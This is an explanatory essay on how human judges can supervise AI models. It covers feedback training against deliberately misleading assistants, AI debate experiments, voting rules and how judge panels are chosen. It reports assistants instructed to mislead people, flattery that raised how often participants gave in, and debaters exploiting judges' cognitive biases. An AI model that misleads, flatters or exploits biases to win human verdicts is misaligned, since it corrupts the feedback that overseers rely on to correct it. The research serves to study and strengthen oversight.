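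Developers can give judges feedback only on questions with checkable answers, such as arithmetic or established medical facts, and not on how a grieving user should be treated. Even on factual questions, feedback may not transfer to new subjects, since students who were unsure of their answers still followed the always-wrong assistant 61% of the time.

Judges may notice a model's errors even when their choices don't show it. In the experiment without feedback, students estimated that always-right assistants made fewer errors than always-wrong ones (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet they followed both equally often in the final conversation. A developer could ask judges how often they think a model was wrong, as well as which answer they accept. The developer would learn little about the model's motives from these estimates, because students who received feedback thought the always-wrong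 assistant was about as likely to be mistaken as to be following instructions to mislead them.

Training could also cover particular tactics, starting with flattery. Jones and colleagues used an AI model to label the tactics in all their conversations. When an assistant's first message flattered the participant, the odds that the participant would give in were about 2.5 times as high, after allowing for how the participant opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference, and they did not test whether a warning about flattery would help. Subtler tactics would be harder to teach, since two of the researchers agreed only weakly on which conversations contained misleading statements (kappa = 0.36).

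### Letting judges hear both sides

AI debate might help judges who can't check an answer themselves. Two models argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. Supporters hope the judge will reject a false argument more easily once an opponent has pointed out its flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which argues for one answer, right or wrong, and takes the judge's questions.

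*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. The researchers recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to assess whether claims about the disease were true. The judges were right about 70% of the time after a debate and about 60% of the time after talking to a single adviser. The study also covered claims about climate change.

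Mainstream judges gained 15.2 points from debate and sceptics gained 4.7. The difference between these gains could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that debate mainly helps people whose beliefs were already closer to the evidence. Mainstream judges also had more room to improve, because they had been somewhat less accurate than sceptics with a single adviser. After a debate, the two groups did about equally well.

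Debaters gave judges conflicting evidence on 67% of claims, while single advisers did so on roughly half. Both rarely appealed to emotion or tried to build rapport.

### A later test with 507 people

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with a similar design. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and recruited 507 people so that about half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Participants chose between two specific statements, such as two accounts of US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again, while others talked to a single adviser.

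| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| **Single adviser** | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| **Debate** | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| **Debate, then a question on a related subject** | 50.6% | 58.4% |

Only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant. It supports the earlier finding that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but the size of the gain is partly due to a low starting score. Unlike the single-adviser group, judges in the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate, they were 9 points ahead of the single-adviser group, but with fewer than 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 15 points.

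An accuracy of 57.6% is also low for supervising advanced AI. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reward the wrong answer more than 40% of the time.

Other research on debate has given mixed results. According to the review by Carro and colleagues, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text that they had too little time to read in full. Debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, but it helped less consistently when debaters and judges had the same information. People judging unfamiliar science may resemble the judges who could not read the text, since the models know facts that the people don't.

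Replacing the human judges with AI models would not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be due to chance. Before the debate, both models were already far more accurate than the human judges, probably because they had learned the facts in training. They would lose that advantage on questions nobody can answer yet.

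Debaters can also exploit judges' biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) examined the reasons people gave after judging debates about stories, where some of the debaters' arguments played on common biases. People who relied on physical evidence tended to be right more often, but no kind of reasoning protected judges from the biases. Teaching judges to look for physical evidence might therefore make them more accurate while still allowing a skilled debater to mislead them.

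### Combining several verdicts

A majority vote makes a panel more accurate than its members if they judge independently and each is right more than half the time. Three judges who are each right 60% of the time will produce a correct majority 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 35% of the time, so judges' accuracy must be raised above 50% before voting helps.

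Carro and colleagues applied different voting rules to the same judges' verdicts. After the debates, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time, majority votes 62.5%, and votes weighted by each judge's confidence 65.3%. There were so few panels that the weighted vote's lead over a simple majority amounts to only a few verdicts. Most of the improvement in accuracy had come from the debate.

Group discussion for up to ten minutes after reading a debate did not improve judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. A developer could save that time by counting independent votes instead.

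Discussion was riskier for panels of copies of one AI model. The researchers gave some copies a true belief and others a false one. In panels of three, a copy that alone gave the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a copy that alone gave the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas, though for panels of three the reversal could be due to chance.

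A developer can also keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. Among judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, accuracy rose to 75%. Only 28% of verdicts met that standard, so the developer would still need another way to judge the remaining 72%, which are probably the harder cases.

Confidence seems to have been more informative here than in the quiz by Jones and colleagues, where 45% of the most confident answers were wrong. The quiz takers had heard no arguments when they stated their confidence, whereas the judges in the debate study had just read the case for each side. The questions also differed, so only measuring confidence before and after a debate on the same questions could show how much the debate contributed.

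### Accuracy and representation

Selecting the most accurate judges is easy to defend when a question has a right answer. It is fair, for example, to let doctors judge whether antibiotics cure colds. But they have no special authority on whether a chatbot should comfort a sick person before correcting her, and a panel of doctors would replace the public's answer with its own.

Judges drawn from one group can give a very different result from the public as a whole. Suppose 35% of adults are graduates, and that 70% of graduates and 38% of other adults want chatbots to correct people first. A panel of graduates would show 70% support for a policy that only 49% of adults want.

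How a developer chooses judges affects legitimacy, meaning whether people have reason to accept a decision they disagree with. People have such a reason when they lose a fair vote, but not when the developer excluded them because people like them supposedly judge badly, particularly if the evidence for the exclusion is weak.

The case for excluding lonely people as judges is weak. Trials have not found that lonely people are more likely to favour warm or flattering answers, and have not tested whether they are less accurate judges. Excluding them would probably not make a model less flattering, because flattery also appeals to people who aren't lonely. It would also leave out many people who use chatbots for company, and they may know best which replies help and which make things worse.

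The case for excluding less educated people is no better. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people with less education changed their minds slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance. Changing one's mind was usually the right response in those experiments, so the result can't show that less educated people are easier to deceive. They may equally have been more willing to accept a correction.

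If a task needs a particular skill, a developer can test judges for it with a short set of questions that have known answers. This selects accurate judges regardless of their education. The test can still change the make-up of the panel, so the developer should compare the panel before and after, and reweight or recruit again if one group's share has shrunk. On questions of value, the developer can test only whether judges have read and understood what they are judging.

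Many ratings mix facts with values, since a rater who calls one answer better may mean that it is more accurate, kinder or both. A developer could separate the two by asking doctors to mark the medical errors in each answer, then showing those marks to a representative panel that chooses between the answers. This would keep the panel from rewarding mistakes out of ignorance, while letting it decide how much kindness matters instead of leaving that to the doctors. The doctors' notes could still sway the panel, so they would need to describe only the errors and not the doctors' own preferences.

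A representative panel may also include too few of the people most at risk. If a chatbot mistreats one user in a thousand, a panel of 500 may not include anyone like that user. In the position paper *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) recommend involving affected people throughout a project. They describe a process, from an Alan Turing Institute workbook, that begins by identifying the groups an AI system is most likely to harm. They expect this to reveal risks that developers would not have thought of, but report no experiment comparing it with other ways of choosing judges. Developers could use such groups to look for harms and a representative panel to decide how to weigh them.

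Organisations outside the AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, also study how models behave. Specialists are a sensible choice for that work, but how much risk the public should accept is a question of values, and a handful of specialists cannot speak for everyone else on it. Readers would need to see the criteria for choosing the specialists to know whose judgment their reports reflect.
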